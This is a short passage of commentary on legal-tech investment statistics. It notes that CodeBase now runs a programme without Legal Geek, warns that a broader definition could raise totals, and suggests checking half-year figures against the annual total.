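CodeBase now runs the programme without Legal Geek and could change the timetable or the rules. A broader definition that included more law firms could raise the total even if investors behaved no differently. The best check will be to apply the old definition to both halves of 2026 and see whether they add up to the annual total. The published half-year figures for 2025 did not add up to that year's total.
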